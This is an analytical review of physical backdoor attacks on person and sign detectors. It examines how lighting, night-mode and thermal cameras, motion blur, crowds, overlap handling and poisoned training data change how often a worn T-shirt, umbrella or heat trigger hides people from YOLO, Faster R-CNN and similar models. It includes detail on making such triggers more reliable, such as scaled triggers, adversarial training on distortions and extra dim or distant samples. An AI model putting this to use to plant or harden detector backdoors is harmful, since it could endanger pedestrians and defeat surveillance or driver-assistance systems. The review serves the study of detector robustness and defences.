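A trigger based on how objects are arranged might avoid some of these problems. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes such a backdoor and tests it on real-world videos with YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. In four videos, misclassification and disappearance attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In two others, with more extreme angles and longer distances, the success rate fell by only 5%. Angle and distance changed together, so the effect of angle alone is unknown. But the result suggests that turning a printed trigger away from the camera would not reliably protect against every kind of physical backdoor.

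## Lighting, weather and motion blur

A trigger shirt's colour in the image depends on the lighting and camera settings as well as the cloth. This matters for the T-shirt backdoor because the blue shirt sets it off but black and yellow versions do not, and a blue shirt can look much like a black one in deep shadow.

### How light changes a trigger's colour

Each pixel has red, green and blue values, usually between 0 and 255. Before the camera processes the image further, each value is roughly proportional to the amount of light and to how strongly the object reflects that colour. The table gives made-up values for a blue shirt with some white in its print, filmed with fixed camera settings.

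| Amount of light | Blue cloth (red, green, blue) | White part of the print |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40, 80, 200 | 230, 230, 230 |
| Three times normal | 120, 240, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |
| One twentieth of normal | 2, 4, 10 | 12, 12, 12 |

In very bright light, pixel values that would exceed 255 stay at 255. The cloth turns pale, and the difference in green between cloth and print falls from 150 to 15. No later processing can recover the lost detail. In very dim light, the colours keep their proportions, but the differences are only a few units. Random sensor noise can hide them, and brightening the image amplifies the noise along with the differences.

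Automatic exposure corrects much of this by changing how long the camera collects light and how strongly it amplifies the signal. But it usually sets one level for the whole frame, so if a bright window or sky is behind the wearer, the camera may reduce the exposure and leave the front of the shirt dark. Automatic colour correction can also go wrong, for instance when yellow lamplight and bluish daylight mix in one scene.

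Faint triggers are especially vulnerable to such changes. In the DETOUR study, Liu and colleagues consider semi-transparent triggers impractical for physical attacks, partly because changes in lighting, printing and material can weaken them.

### Virtual tests of dim and bright light

Qian and colleagues tested three light levels indoors and three outdoors by changing the strength of the light sources in their virtual world. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the person wearing the trigger. The counts again assume 24 images per result. The light settings are the researchers' own numbers, and a setting of 100 may not mean the same brightness indoors and outdoors.

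| Light setting | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 0.1 | 4.16% (1) | 4.16% (1) | 87.50% (21) |
| Indoors, 10 | 0% (0) | 79.16% (19) | 95.83% (23) |
| Indoors, 100 | 0% (0) | 8.33% (2) | 58.33% (14) |
| Outdoors, 50 | 0% (0) | 100% (24) | 100% (24) |
| Outdoors, 100 | 0% (0) | 75.00% (18) | 83.33% (20) |
| Outdoors, 150 | 0% (0) | 33.33% (8) | 66.66% (16) |

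Indoors, the ordinary backdoor failed in both very dim and very bright light. The clean detector found the person in all but one of these images, so the people were still recognisable when the trigger no longer worked.

The evidence that bright light weakens a backdoor is stronger than the evidence that darkness does. Both backdoors were much less successful at the brightest setting, indoors and outdoors. In the dark room, the strengthened backdoor hid only two fewer people than at the middle setting, which could be chance. Qian and colleagues suggest that excessive brightness destroys most of the trigger's features, which is consistent with pixel values being capped at 255.

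These tests may underestimate the effect of darkness, because computer-generated images normally lack the sensor noise of a real camera. They may also overestimate the effect of sunlight. The brightest outdoor setting is only three times as bright as the dimmest. A real camera's automatic exposure could easily correct for that difference, but Qian and colleagues do not mention automatic exposure in their virtual camera.

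### Edited photographs

Qian and colleagues also edited COCO photographs with pasted triggers to imitate rain, blur, noise and changes in light. They compared the strengthened backdoor with a version trained on scaled triggers but not on distorted ones. The table gives the attack success rate at some of the levels they tested.

| Edit | Level | Scaled triggers only | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
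| None | – | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Colour saturation | 0.8 times the original | 55.4% | 67.8% |
| Colour saturation | 0.2 times the original | 25.4% | 45.1% |
| Colour saturation | 1.2 times the original | 16.0% | 38.0% |
| Rain | 50 drops | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Rain | 250 drops | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Motion blur | degree 20 | 76.3% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur | degree 50 | 21.2% | 34.1% |
| Motion blur | degree 75 | 10.4% | 15.4% |
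| Random noise | variance 0.2 | 78.9% | 85.1% |
| Random noise | variance 0.4 | 48.1% | 66.8% |

Reducing saturation by a fifth lowered the success rate of the backdoor with scaled triggers by 28 percentage points but left the clean detector's mAP unchanged. This suggests that colour matters even when the trigger is a picture of a face. However, saturation is only a rough substitute for lighting, since it measures how vivid colours are rather than how bright.

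Increasing saturation by a fifth lowered the clean detector's mAP from 52.8 to 40.4, whereas removing four fifths of the saturation lowered it only to 49.2. The first result is hard to interpret, because such a small increase should hardly affect a detector. The filter may have damaged the images in some other way, for example by mishandling values above the maximum.

Simulated rain had little effect on the strengthened backdoor. Qian and colleagues explain that the drops were spread fairly evenly over the image and did not completely cover the trigger's important features. The rain filter was also mild; the clean detector's mAP was practically the same with 250 drops as with none.

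Real rain changes the scene in ways that a rain filter, which adds marks to a finished photograph, does not. It can darken cloth, leave drops on the lens and make distant people look hazy. Rain clouds also reduce the light, and people may cover a T-shirt with a jacket. Rain in the virtual world is somewhat more realistic than a filter because the drops fall between the camera and the person. Qian and colleagues call the strengthened backdoor robust to this virtual rain but give no success rates. They note that 150 or more drops per square metre partly hid the person. In their real rooftop videos, the strengthened backdoor did somewhat better in rain than in sun.

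The blur test also seems to have blurred only the pasted trigger. As the blur increased, the clean detector's AP for "person" rose from 60.5 to 68.7 and its mAP stayed at about 53, whereas heavy blur over the whole photograph would have lowered both. The AP for "person" seems to have risen because the blurred trigger covered less of the person's detail. This makes the test less realistic than it appears, because when a real person moves, the body blurs along with the shirt, and even a clean detector may miss them.

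### How much a moving print blurs

Motion blur appears when an object moves while the camera is collecting light for a frame. For sideways movement:

blur as a share of the print's width = speed × exposure time ÷ real width of the print

Distance and focal length do not appear in the formula because they change the size of the blur and of the print by the same factor. For a print 25 cm wide on someone walking sideways at 1.4 m per second, the blur is:

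| Exposure time | Blur, share of the print's width |
|---|---|
| 1/1000 second | 0.6% |
| 1/60 second | 9% |
| 1/15 second | 37% |

Someone walking towards the camera causes much less blur than someone walking across its view. Dim light makes blur worse because the camera needs a longer exposure, so a test that varies only movement or only light can miss their combined effect. Ma and colleagues filmed at 60 frames a second, which normally limits the exposure to 1/60 second. A surveillance camera that records 15 frames a second could blur the print four times as much in the dark. Neither of the two main studies reports how blurred the print was in its real videos.

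### Backlight, darkness and sun in the T-shirt videos

Ma and colleagues filmed their T-shirt in a partly backlit corridor, on a car park ramp that led from a dark area into daylight, on a basketball court in bright sunshine, and in a poorly lit canteen.

They found higher average success rates on the open ground than in the indoor videos of seated people, and suggested that better light outdoors made the trigger easier to recognise. But the wearer also turned farther in two of the three indoor videos than in any open-ground video, and stood up and sat down in the third.

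For a fairer comparison, the table gives average success rates for only the videos in which the wearer faced the camera. The researchers altered the training of only the Faster R-CNN.

| Light (number of videos) | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal room light (1) | about 1 m | 100% | 87.4% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Poor light, canteen (2) | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
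| Partly backlit corridor (1) | 0–5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 98.7% |
| Dark to bright, car park (3) | 0–8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal sunlight, open ground (2) | 0–7 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Bright sunshine, court (3) | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 88.5% |

At roughly the same viewing angle, the attack did not succeed more often in better light. All four detectors missed the wearer in every counted frame in the two darkest places, the canteen and the car park. Faster R-CNN found the wearer most often in the brightest place, although greater distances and more crowded scenes may have contributed.

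The full set of videos does not support the lighting explanation either. Against CenterNet, the attack succeeded more often indoors, at 100% in all three videos compared with 98.4% on the open ground. Its lower indoor average against YOLOv3 comes entirely from the two videos in which the wearer turned, and its lower indoor average against YOLOv4 comes mostly from the one in which the wearer stood up and sat down. Posture and viewing angle therefore explain the results at least as plausibly as light does.

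The corridor is the only scene that Ma and colleagues label as backlit, and it produced CenterNet's lowest attack success rate in any of the 16 videos, 91%. The attack failed for about one second of the video. Backlight might have caused this, but YOLOv4 never detected the wearer in the same footage.

Light may still affect the backdoor. The detectors had trained on 50 extra images that included poor light, and YOLOv3 did worse in several scenes when trained without them. Ma and colleagues give no light measurements, only descriptions such as "low light". Their phone probably brightened the dark scenes automatically, so the shirt's appearance in the video may have changed less than the light did. A surveillance camera with a less capable sensor could give different results.

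*CIS-BA*, by comparison, uses a trigger that does not depend on colour. Its backdoor responds to a person holding an umbrella overhead, and it also worked with a different umbrella. The table shows how often the detectors missed the person in three videos.

| Light | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 100% | 100% |
| Strong sunlight | 3–9 m | 100% | 100% |
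| Shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | 99.85% | 100% |

Backlight should affect an umbrella trigger less than a blue shirt, because an umbrella above a head has a recognisable outline even when the camera records both as dark shapes. The results fit this expectation, but the T-shirt also worked well in most difficult light and *CIS-BA* includes no dark video, so the two studies do not establish which kind of trigger works better in poor light.

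### Cameras that switch to near-infrared at night

Many surveillance cameras stop recording ordinary colour at night. According to *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), these cameras use a filter to block infrared light during the day and move it aside at night. They then light the scene with small lamps around the lens, typically at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres, which people cannot see.

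The image becomes grey because the sensor's red, green and blue elements respond almost equally at this wavelength. Many dyes and fabrics also reflect similar amounts of near-infrared light, so patterns fade along with colours. In a public dataset that Niu and colleagues examined, people's clothes often looked uniformly white.

When the camera switches to night mode, a blue shirt with a bear could therefore look nearly the same as the black and yellow versions, and the bear might disappear. If so, the T-shirt backdoor would stop working. Some prints would remain visible, because materials reflect near-infrared light differently. Black plastic tape, for example, still looks dark. No one seems to have tested a backdoored person detector with a worn trigger on a night-mode camera.

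When lamps sit next to the lens, a reflective surface can return their light straight to the camera and overexpose part of the image. Niu and colleagues point out that automatic exposure may then darken the rest. A reflective strip on one person's jacket could therefore change how a trigger on another person looks.

### Heat as a trigger

Thermal cameras record a different kind of infrared, with wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, which people and objects emit. They work in complete darkness because their images depend on temperature instead of lighting. Ma and colleagues credit Yin and colleagues (2024) with the first backdoor attack on thermal detectors. The trigger was a patch with a chosen temperature, which appears in the image as a certain shade of grey.

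The researchers found that nearly all the images in their datasets used the full range of greys, with 0 for the coldest point in the scene and 255 for the hottest. If the scale between them is even:

grey level = 255 × (trigger temperature − lowest temperature) ÷ (highest temperature − lowest temperature)

If a trigger is at 40°C and the rest of the scene ranges from 10 to 45°C, the trigger's grey level is 255 × 30 ÷ 35, or about 219. If a car with a 90°C exhaust pipe then drives into view, the grey level falls to 255 × 30 ÷ 80, or about 96, although the trigger's temperature has not changed. The surroundings can therefore change a thermal trigger's appearance, much as backlight changes a shirt's.

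A plain grey patch has few features that distinguish it from ordinary warm or cold objects. When its grey level was close to the middle of the range, the backdoored detector performed poorly on normal images. Shrinking the patch also made the detector much worse at finding people in normal images, although the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time.

Methods designed for visible light did not transfer well to thermal images. The disappearance attack succeeded 45% of the time with Chan and colleagues' triggers and attack methods, compared with 99% with the researchers' own. The researchers poisoned 20% of the data in both cases. They also trained backdoors that responded only to certain temperatures, so an attacker could switch the trigger on by warming or cooling it.

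In physical tests with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park, the attack's highest success rate was 98%. The tests show that a heat trigger can work outside a computer, but not how reliably it works as the surrounding temperature changes.

*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how a hot object elsewhere in the scene affects thermal-camera detectors without backdoors. Many thermal cameras adjust contrast by giving more grey levels to the temperatures that fill most of the image. When temperatures in the scene vary widely, this adjustment can stop working, and the camera falls back to an even scale like the one in the formula. A heat lamp can then make a pedestrian fade into the background.

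This effect reduced mAP for pedestrian detection by up to 50%. In road tests at speeds of up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians. Tests of thermal backdoors therefore need a clean baseline too. Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed an improved contrast adjustment that limited the loss of mAP to 4%.

*Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) extends backdoors to models that combine visible and thermal images. These models label every pixel of a street scene instead of drawing boxes. The attack uses two matching triggers, one for each kind of image. The thermal trigger is a black-and-white checkerboard, because complex heat patterns would be hard to produce with simple heating devices or cooling materials.

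Clothing designed to hide people from paired visible and thermal cameras has so far relied mainly on adversarial patterns rather than backdoors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* points out that patterns made for visible light do not show up properly in thermal images. The same should be true of an ordinary printed T-shirt, so a thermal camera could serve as a second check. Santos notes that night-time surveillance often uses thermal cameras, alone or paired with visible ones, and that an attack's success in visible light may be a poor guide to how it performs against a system that combines the two.

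## Crowds and overlapping people

A crowd can interfere with a worn trigger because someone may stand in front of the print, the boxes around neighbouring people may overlap, and people farther back look smaller. The number of people in view should matter much less. YOLOv3 and similar networks score each part of an image mainly from the pixels around it, so a person on the far side of the frame has little influence on the wearer's score. DETR could behave differently because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it relates all parts of the image to one another.

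### Videos with more than ten people

Ma and colleagues filmed three videos on a basketball court with more than ten people in view, some of them playing basketball in the background. The volunteers walked back and forth within 10 m of the camera, and the wearer faced it throughout. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with altered training for Faster R-CNN only.

| Length | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
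|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 100 | 98.28 | 100 | 89.51 |
| 8 s | 100 | 99.05 | 100 | 83.11 |
| 9 s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.97 |

Faster R-CNN found the wearer for roughly 0.6 to 1.4 seconds in each video. If those detections were consecutive, they would be enough to start a track under the common settings described earlier. The lowest of these rates, 83%, is close to the 84 to 85% in the two indoor videos where the wearer turned, although those showed only two people.

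The two canteen videos are a more natural test because the people around the wearer did not know about the experiment and had no reason to keep out of the way. All four detectors missed the wearer in every counted frame. However, the videos total only about 8 seconds, and the wearer was always less than 4 m from the camera and within 10 degrees of facing it. Ma and colleagues attribute the high success rate to these conditions. The short distance also left little room for anyone to step between the wearer and the camera.

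Grouping all the videos by the number of people in view gives the following averages:

| People in view (number of videos) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (7) | 95.6 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| 3–6 (6) | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| More than 10, court (3) | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Canteen crowd (2) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

There is no downward trend for the one-stage detectors. The groups also differ in distance, light and viewing angle, so a fairer comparison uses two open-ground videos with the same listed conditions, one with four people and one with six. All three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in every counted frame of both videos. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 100% of frames with four people and 95% with six. One pair of videos is not enough to tell whether the extra people caused that difference.

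Distance is a more likely cause of the low rates on the court than crowding. When Ma and colleagues trained YOLOv3 without the 50 extra dim and distant images, its rates in the three court videos were 99%, 72% and 58%, although the listed number of people was the same in all three. The rate was also only 70% in a car park video with two people. After further training on clean data, CenterNet's rate was about as low in the two-person corridor video as on the court.

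The videos are therefore good evidence that people elsewhere in the picture do not disturb the backdoor. In the 2022 version of the study, Ma and colleagues went further and said that, in principle, the number of people does not affect the attack. That is reasonable if the print stays in view, but they report no measurements for a dense crowd in which people repeatedly cover one another. The court had more than ten people spread over a large area, and they give no head count for the canteen.

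Ma and colleagues write that the detectors found the bystanders in the videos normally, but they support this with example frames instead of a detection rate. A rate would be useful because a poorly confined backdoor can also hide bystanders, as the failed variant in *TransCAB* did.

### When someone blocks the print

A person standing in front of the wearer can lower or raise the measured success rate. If they cover the print but not the wearer's head, the backdoor may fail and the detector may find the wearer. The rate can rise if they cover the wearer's arms and legs but not the print, because even a clean detector may then miss the wearer, and that miss would be counted as a backdoor success.

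The camera's height partly determines which of these happens. A camera at head height shows almost nothing of someone directly behind a person of the same height. A raised camera looks over the front person's head, and on level ground the lowest visible point on the wearer is at:

height = H − (H − h) × d ÷ (d − g)

Here H is the camera's height, h is the height of the person in front, d is the wearer's distance from the foot of the camera pole, and g is the gap between the two people. The table assumes a camera 5 m up, a person 1.7 m tall standing 1 m in front, and a print 25 cm tall centred 1.3 m above the ground.

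| Wearer's distance from the pole | Lowest visible point | Share of the print in view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.88 m | 100% |
| 10 m | 1.33 m | 37% |
| 20 m | 1.53 m | 0%, but the head is in view |

A camera mounted high on a pole could capture the printed trigger clearly even in a crowd if the wearer is near the pole. Farther away, it would often capture the wearer's head but not the print. A system that detects people by their heads might then find the wearer, although the small size of the head would make this harder.

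None of the main studies measured how the attack's success falls as another person covers more of the print. Qian and colleagues varied distance, angle, light and rain, but not crowding. A simple, direct test would be to have a volunteer hold a plain board in front of the shirt, covering a quarter, half and three quarters of the print, and run a clean detector on the same footage for comparison.

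### How a neighbour's box changes the count

In a crowd, a box around someone else can overlap the wearer's true box enough to pass the 0.5 IoU test, and the frame then does not count as a miss. For two boxes of the same size, side by side at the same height:

IoU = (w − s) ÷ (w + s)

where w is the width of each box and s is the sideways distance between their centres. With boxes 100 pixels wide, a neighbour's box passes the 0.5 test when the centres are less than about 33 pixels apart. If 100 pixels correspond to half a metre, that is about 17 cm, so the two people must be nearly in line with the camera.

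Overlap also affects non-maximum suppression, which does not distinguish duplicate boxes on one person from boxes on two overlapping people. The table shows what happens to a pair of correct boxes, each 100 pixels wide, under three IoU limits for removing duplicates.

| Distance between centres | IoU | Neighbour's box counts as finding the wearer | Lower-scoring box, limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.7 |
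|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 0.74 | yes | removed | removed | removed |
| 30 pixels | 0.54 | yes | removed | removed | kept |
| 40 pixels | 0.43 | no | removed | kept | kept |
| 60 pixels | 0.25 | no | kept | kept | kept |

Suppose the wearer and a neighbour are 30 pixels apart and the backdoor works perfectly. The detector outputs no box for the wearer and one for the neighbour, with a score of 0.9. The neighbour's box has an IoU of 0.54 with the wearer's true box, so the rule counts the wearer as detected and the successful attack as a failure.

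The opposite error can occur when the wearer and the neighbour are 40 pixels apart. Suppose the backdoor lowers the wearer's score from 0.95 to only 0.6, still above a confidence threshold of 0.5. If the wearer were alone, their box would appear in the output. But with an overlap limit of 0.3, non-maximum suppression keeps the neighbour's higher-scoring box and removes the wearer's. The neighbour's box has an IoU of only 0.43 with the wearer's true box, so the frame counts as a success for the attack. Without the backdoor, the wearer would have had the higher score, and non-maximum suppression would have removed the neighbour's box instead.

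The first error would not occur if each predicted box could match only one person, as in the usual AP calculation. Ma and colleagues do not mention this step or report the overlap limit or how often people overlapped. The effect on their published rates is probably small, because most of their scenes have few people and the rates are close to 100%, but the effect could be large in a packed station.

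The choice of limit varies. The example code in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses 0.3, which would remove one of the two people in the third row of the table. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports an extreme case of how a low limit can affect groups of pedestrians. Its detector used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Raising the limit for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased overall mAP from 0.08 to 0.43, while turning off duplicate removal reduced it to 0.04. The size of the gain may not carry over to cameras, but the same trade-off applies to them.

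On CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded photographs, the effect was much smaller. *Order Matters* (2026) reports that a limit of 0.7 removed some correct boxes and lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while limits of 0.8 and 0.9 left more duplicates but typically raised AP by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Some crowd detectors are designed to avoid the problem. *CrowdQuery* (2025) describes one in which a candidate region can produce boxes for several people, and these boxes cannot remove one another. In such a detector, a wearer's weakened box might survive next to a neighbour's stronger one.

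### Several people with the trigger

Ma and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a company uniform as the trigger, so that a self-driving car would ignore everyone wearing it. Their videos do not test this, because each has only one person in the blue shirt. *BadDet+* does not test it either, because it uses a separate copy of the image for each object and puts the trigger on only that object.

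Some digital tests included several triggers at once. As *BadDet+* notes, Chan and colleagues measured their disappearance attack on images in which every object had the trigger, and AP for "person" fell sharply. Qian and colleagues also seem to have pasted the trigger onto every person in their attacked COCO photographs, where their backdoor with scaled triggers hid 86% of people. Several triggers evidently do not cancel one another out. But neither study breaks down its results by the number of triggers in an image, and pasted triggers cannot be hidden behind a neighbour's shoulder as real ones can.

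Hiding a whole group is harder than hiding one person. If the detector misses each wearer in 98% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses all five members of a group in 90% of frames (0.98^5). At 94% per person, it misses all five in 73%. The misses are probably not independent, because the group shares the same light and distance, so the true figures could be higher. But the wearers may also block one another's prints, which would lower them. Several wearers can also defeat some defences that work by masking parts of the image.

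### An umbrella as part of the trigger

The umbrella backdoor in *CIS-BA* responds to the position of a person's bounding box relative to an umbrella's. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie within the umbrella's width.

For example, an umbrella's box might run from 100 to 220 pixels across the image and from 50 to 110 pixels down. A person whose box runs from 125 to 195 pixels across and has its top edge 90 pixels down meets all the conditions. If the person moves 30 pixels to the left, the left edge of their box falls outside the umbrella's width and the relation no longer counts as a trigger.

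The researchers found 1,779 suitable photographs among the 118,287 COCO training images, or 1.5%. They left the photographs unchanged and deleted the boxes around the people under umbrellas. The photographs contained 3,645 matching pairs of a person and an umbrella, about two per image, so the detectors often trained on several triggers at once.

The earlier sections on angle and light include some of the physical results. In another video, a person with an umbrella walked between 1 and 17 m from the camera, and YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 missed the person in 98% and 96% of frames, respectively. Three other videos tested the relation between person and umbrella by moving the umbrella in and out of position. Each video had a different combination of people and umbrellas, with the people always 5.5 m from the camera and facing it. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the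 person.

| Combination | Umbrella in position: YOLOv3 / YOLOv8 | Out of position: YOLOv3 / YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| First person, first umbrella | 96.7% / 97.1% | 0% / 0.3% |
| Second person, first umbrella | 96.5% / 98.8% | 0% / 0.1% |
| First person, second umbrella | 93.0% / 91.9% | 1.4% / 4.5% |

The backdoor distinguished the two states well. The last video had the most errors, and its failures and false alarms came from frames in which the boxes barely met or barely missed the conditions. False alarms were more common in the version that relabelled the person as a stop sign, at up to 11% on YOLOv8.

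In a crowd, such borderline cases could become common. Someone who walks in front of another person's umbrella may have a box in exactly the position that the rule describes. A detector that learned the rule literally would miss this person too, but one that learned what holding an umbrella looks like might not. *CIS-BA* includes an image of three people in which the relabelling attack affected only the one who met the conditions, but it reports no success rate for crowded scenes.

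The larger risk is to people who have nothing to do with the attack. Few bystanders will happen to wear a bear T-shirt, but on a rainy day a street may be full of people holding umbrellas. A driver-assistance system with a backdoor triggered by umbrellas could miss many of them at once, even with no attacker present.

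## How training examples change which conditions matter

Ma and colleagues rank the conditions that affect their T-shirt backdoor in two different ways. In the introduction to their 2025 study, they name distance and lighting as the most critical factors, because both affect how well the camera captures the trigger. In discussing their results, they instead name angle and lighting, and write that the attack works well at larger distances. They don't comment on the difference. It may come from the training data, because the conditions that weakened the backdoor changed when they added 50 poisoned samples to the training set.

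### What 50 images changed

When Ma and colleagues added the 50 dim and distant samples to the original 502, the attack's average success rate against YOLOv3 over the 16 videos rose from 85.88% to 97.88%. In one nine-second basketball court video, the rate rose from 58.17%, when the detector found the wearer for nearly four seconds, to 100%. The number of videos in which YOLOv3 never found the wearer rose from 3 to 11.

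Grouping the videos by what the wearer did shows where the improvement came from:

| Videos (number) | 502 samples | 552 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer faces the camera, up to 5–10 m away (9) | 82.1% | 99.8% |
| Wearer turns (5) | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Wearer faces the camera about 1 m away (1) | 100% | 100% |
| Camera moves around the wearer (1) | 100% | 100% |

With 502 samples, the attack did worst when the wearer faced the camera from farther away. With the extra samples, it almost never failed under that condition and did worst on videos in which the wearer turned. A reader would probably rank distance above angle from the first results alone, and angle above distance from the later ones alone. This may explain the two rankings, but Ma and colleagues don't say which results each one is based on.

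A backdoor can therefore seem unaffected by a condition because its training examples included that condition. Distance still made the T-shirt backdoor easier to weaken with further training on clean images. Distance or poor light is unreliable protection for a defender, even if a published test shows a backdoor failing in those conditions. An attacker who supplies only data may be able to fix the weakness with a few dozen photographs.

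The comparison does not show which property of the 50 images helped. Some were dim and some were distant, and they also increased the number of poisoned samples by 10%. Adding 50 ordinary samples instead would have shown whether the number mattered, but the study did not test this.

The court was in bright sunshine, so the distant images are more likely than the dim ones to explain the improvement there. At the car park entrance, the farthest point was also the darkest, so either kind could have helped. In one indoor video, the rate rose from 67% to 89% although the wearer was only one or two metres away. Ma and colleagues list the light in that video as normal but elsewhere describe the indoor lighting as suboptimal. Either the dim images helped there or the extra samples also helped in conditions they were not chosen for.

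The videos vary several conditions at once, and even those with the same listed distance, angle and light had very different results before the extra samples were added. The rates were 83%, 100% and 70% at the car park, and 100% and 77% in two open-ground videos with the wearer facing the camera. On the court, they ranged from 58% to 99%, a wider gap than the 24 points between the best and worst scene averages. Some unlisted condition must have mattered, such as how long the wearer stayed at the far end or how the shirt hung.

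Random variation in training may also have contributed. Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives slightly different detectors, and the study reports only one result for each training set. In one video, the rate fell from 98.2% to 96.9% with the extra samples.

### More examples or more varied ones

Tests with pasted triggers suggest that variety matters more than number once there are enough poisoned samples. Qian and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on COCO photographs with triggers scaled to each person, at six poisoning rates:

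| Poisoning rate | Share of people hidden |
|---|---|
| 1% | 57.5% |
| 2% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 90.0% |

Increasing the share of poisoned data from 5% to 50% added only five percentage points. The paper's version of Chan and colleagues' attack, which apparently used a fixed-size trigger, hid 20% of people at a poisoning rate of 10%. The scaled trigger hid nearly three times as many with a tenth of the poisoned data.

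These results also make it less likely that the T-shirt backdoor improved simply because it had 10% more samples. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 5% added about seven points, while the T-shirt backdoor gained 12 points with only 10% more samples. This evidence is only indirect because the triggers and detectors differ.

Some kinds of variety in the poisoned images don't help. Qian and colleagues also adapted four methods from image classification, each of which varies the images in one way: distance, rotation, brightness or random noise. These backdoors hid only 17 to 24% of people. Even on noisy test images, the one trained with noise hid no more than 24%. They suggest this is because a single kind of change covers too little of what can happen to a trigger. The poor result for distance is puzzling because scaling the trigger to each person also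 imitates distance and worked far better.

How much the trigger's position in the image matters also depends on training. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with the trigger always in the top-left corner, then moved it to 144 points across the image. For triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide, the average success rate was about 4%. Within 80 pixels of the corner, the average was 13% for a 10-pixel trigger and 51% for a 50-pixel one. They call this spread to nearby positions the "trigger radiating effect". Their DETOUR attack, which trains with the trigger in many places, was much less sensitive to position.

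### Training on the hardest distortions

An attacker can have software search for difficult training examples instead of choosing them by hand. Qian and colleagues did this for their strengthened backdoor with a method they call malicious adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training makes a model more reliable by finding small changes to an image that cause errors, then training the model on the changed images with correct labels. The malicious version searches for distortions of the trigger that make the backdoored detector find the person again, then trains the detector to miss the person despite those distortions.

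Nobody can simulate every combination of glare, shadow and rain in advance, but training on the distortions that weaken the backdoor most may also prepare it for many milder ones. The search changes pixels directly rather than imitating real light or weather, so only real footage can show whether the method works in the physical world.

In nine real videos, the strengthened backdoor made YOLOv5 miss the wearer in far more frames than the ordinary one did. Each cell gives the percentage of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the wearer across the three videos of that scene.

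| Scene | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5.0, 1.4, 2.7 | 17.6, 21.8, 7.0 | 67.7, 69.0, 40.9 |
| Rooftop, sun | 3.7, 2.6, 0.6 | 5.3, 3.5, 4.9 | 62.6, 61.4, 35.9 |
| Rooftop, rain | 2.6, 0.6, 1.3 | 5.0, 4.4, 6.1 | 61.4, 78.1, 66.9 |

On the rooftop, the ordinary backdoor's rate was on average only three percentage points above the clean detector's, so it hardly worked there. Even in the strengthened backdoor's best video, the detector found the wearer in more than a fifth of frames.

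Training again changed which conditions seemed to matter. With the ordinary backdoor, the average was 15% in the corridor and 5% on the rooftop, so being outdoors seemed to be a serious obstacle. With the strengthened backdoor, the averages were 59% and 61%, and the large gap between indoors and outdoors was gone. Three videos per scene are too few to rank the scenes reliably, because videos of the same scene differ so much.

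How much of the improvement comes from the distortions depends on what the ordinary backdoor was. It was probably Qian and colleagues' version of the attack by Chan and colleagues, which they name as the baseline when they describe their set-up. In the results for the real videos, however, they label it only "Baseline". They replace it with their own backdoor with scaled triggers, but only for the tests on edited photographs. They also describe the virtual results as better than previous work.

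Some doubt remains because the caption of a later table seems to use "Backdoor object detector", the paper's name for the backdoor with scaled triggers, for the row labelled "Baseline". If the likelier reading is right, the rise from an average of 8% to 60% is the combined effect of scaling the trigger and training on distortions. A test of the method's components does not separate the two either, because all six of its figures for the full method are identical to those given elsewhere for scaled triggers alone.

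### From pasted triggers to real ones

Pasting a trigger into existing photographs is easier than filming a real one, but the resulting training images differ from what the camera records. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined this difference with traffic signs and vehicles. It found that the usual digital poisoning did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it had worked for image classification.

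Doan, Nguyen and colleagues released a test set of 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. They filmed the signs from 10 to 60 m away, using a phone mounted on the dashboard of a car that drove past at 30 to 80 km/h. The triggers on the signs were a Post-it note and a flower sticker. They filmed the vehicles from a drone flying 20 m above cars that had stickers on top. The videos include direct sunlight and shade.

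Doan and colleagues also developed their own attack, Morphing, and report that it was remarkably successful with physical triggers. According to *BadDet+*, Morphing uses a collection of images of real triggers and inserts extra objects into empty parts of the training scenes. In *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues list stop, give-way, T-junction, right-turn and 80 km/h speed-limit signs among those that a physical trigger made undetectable.

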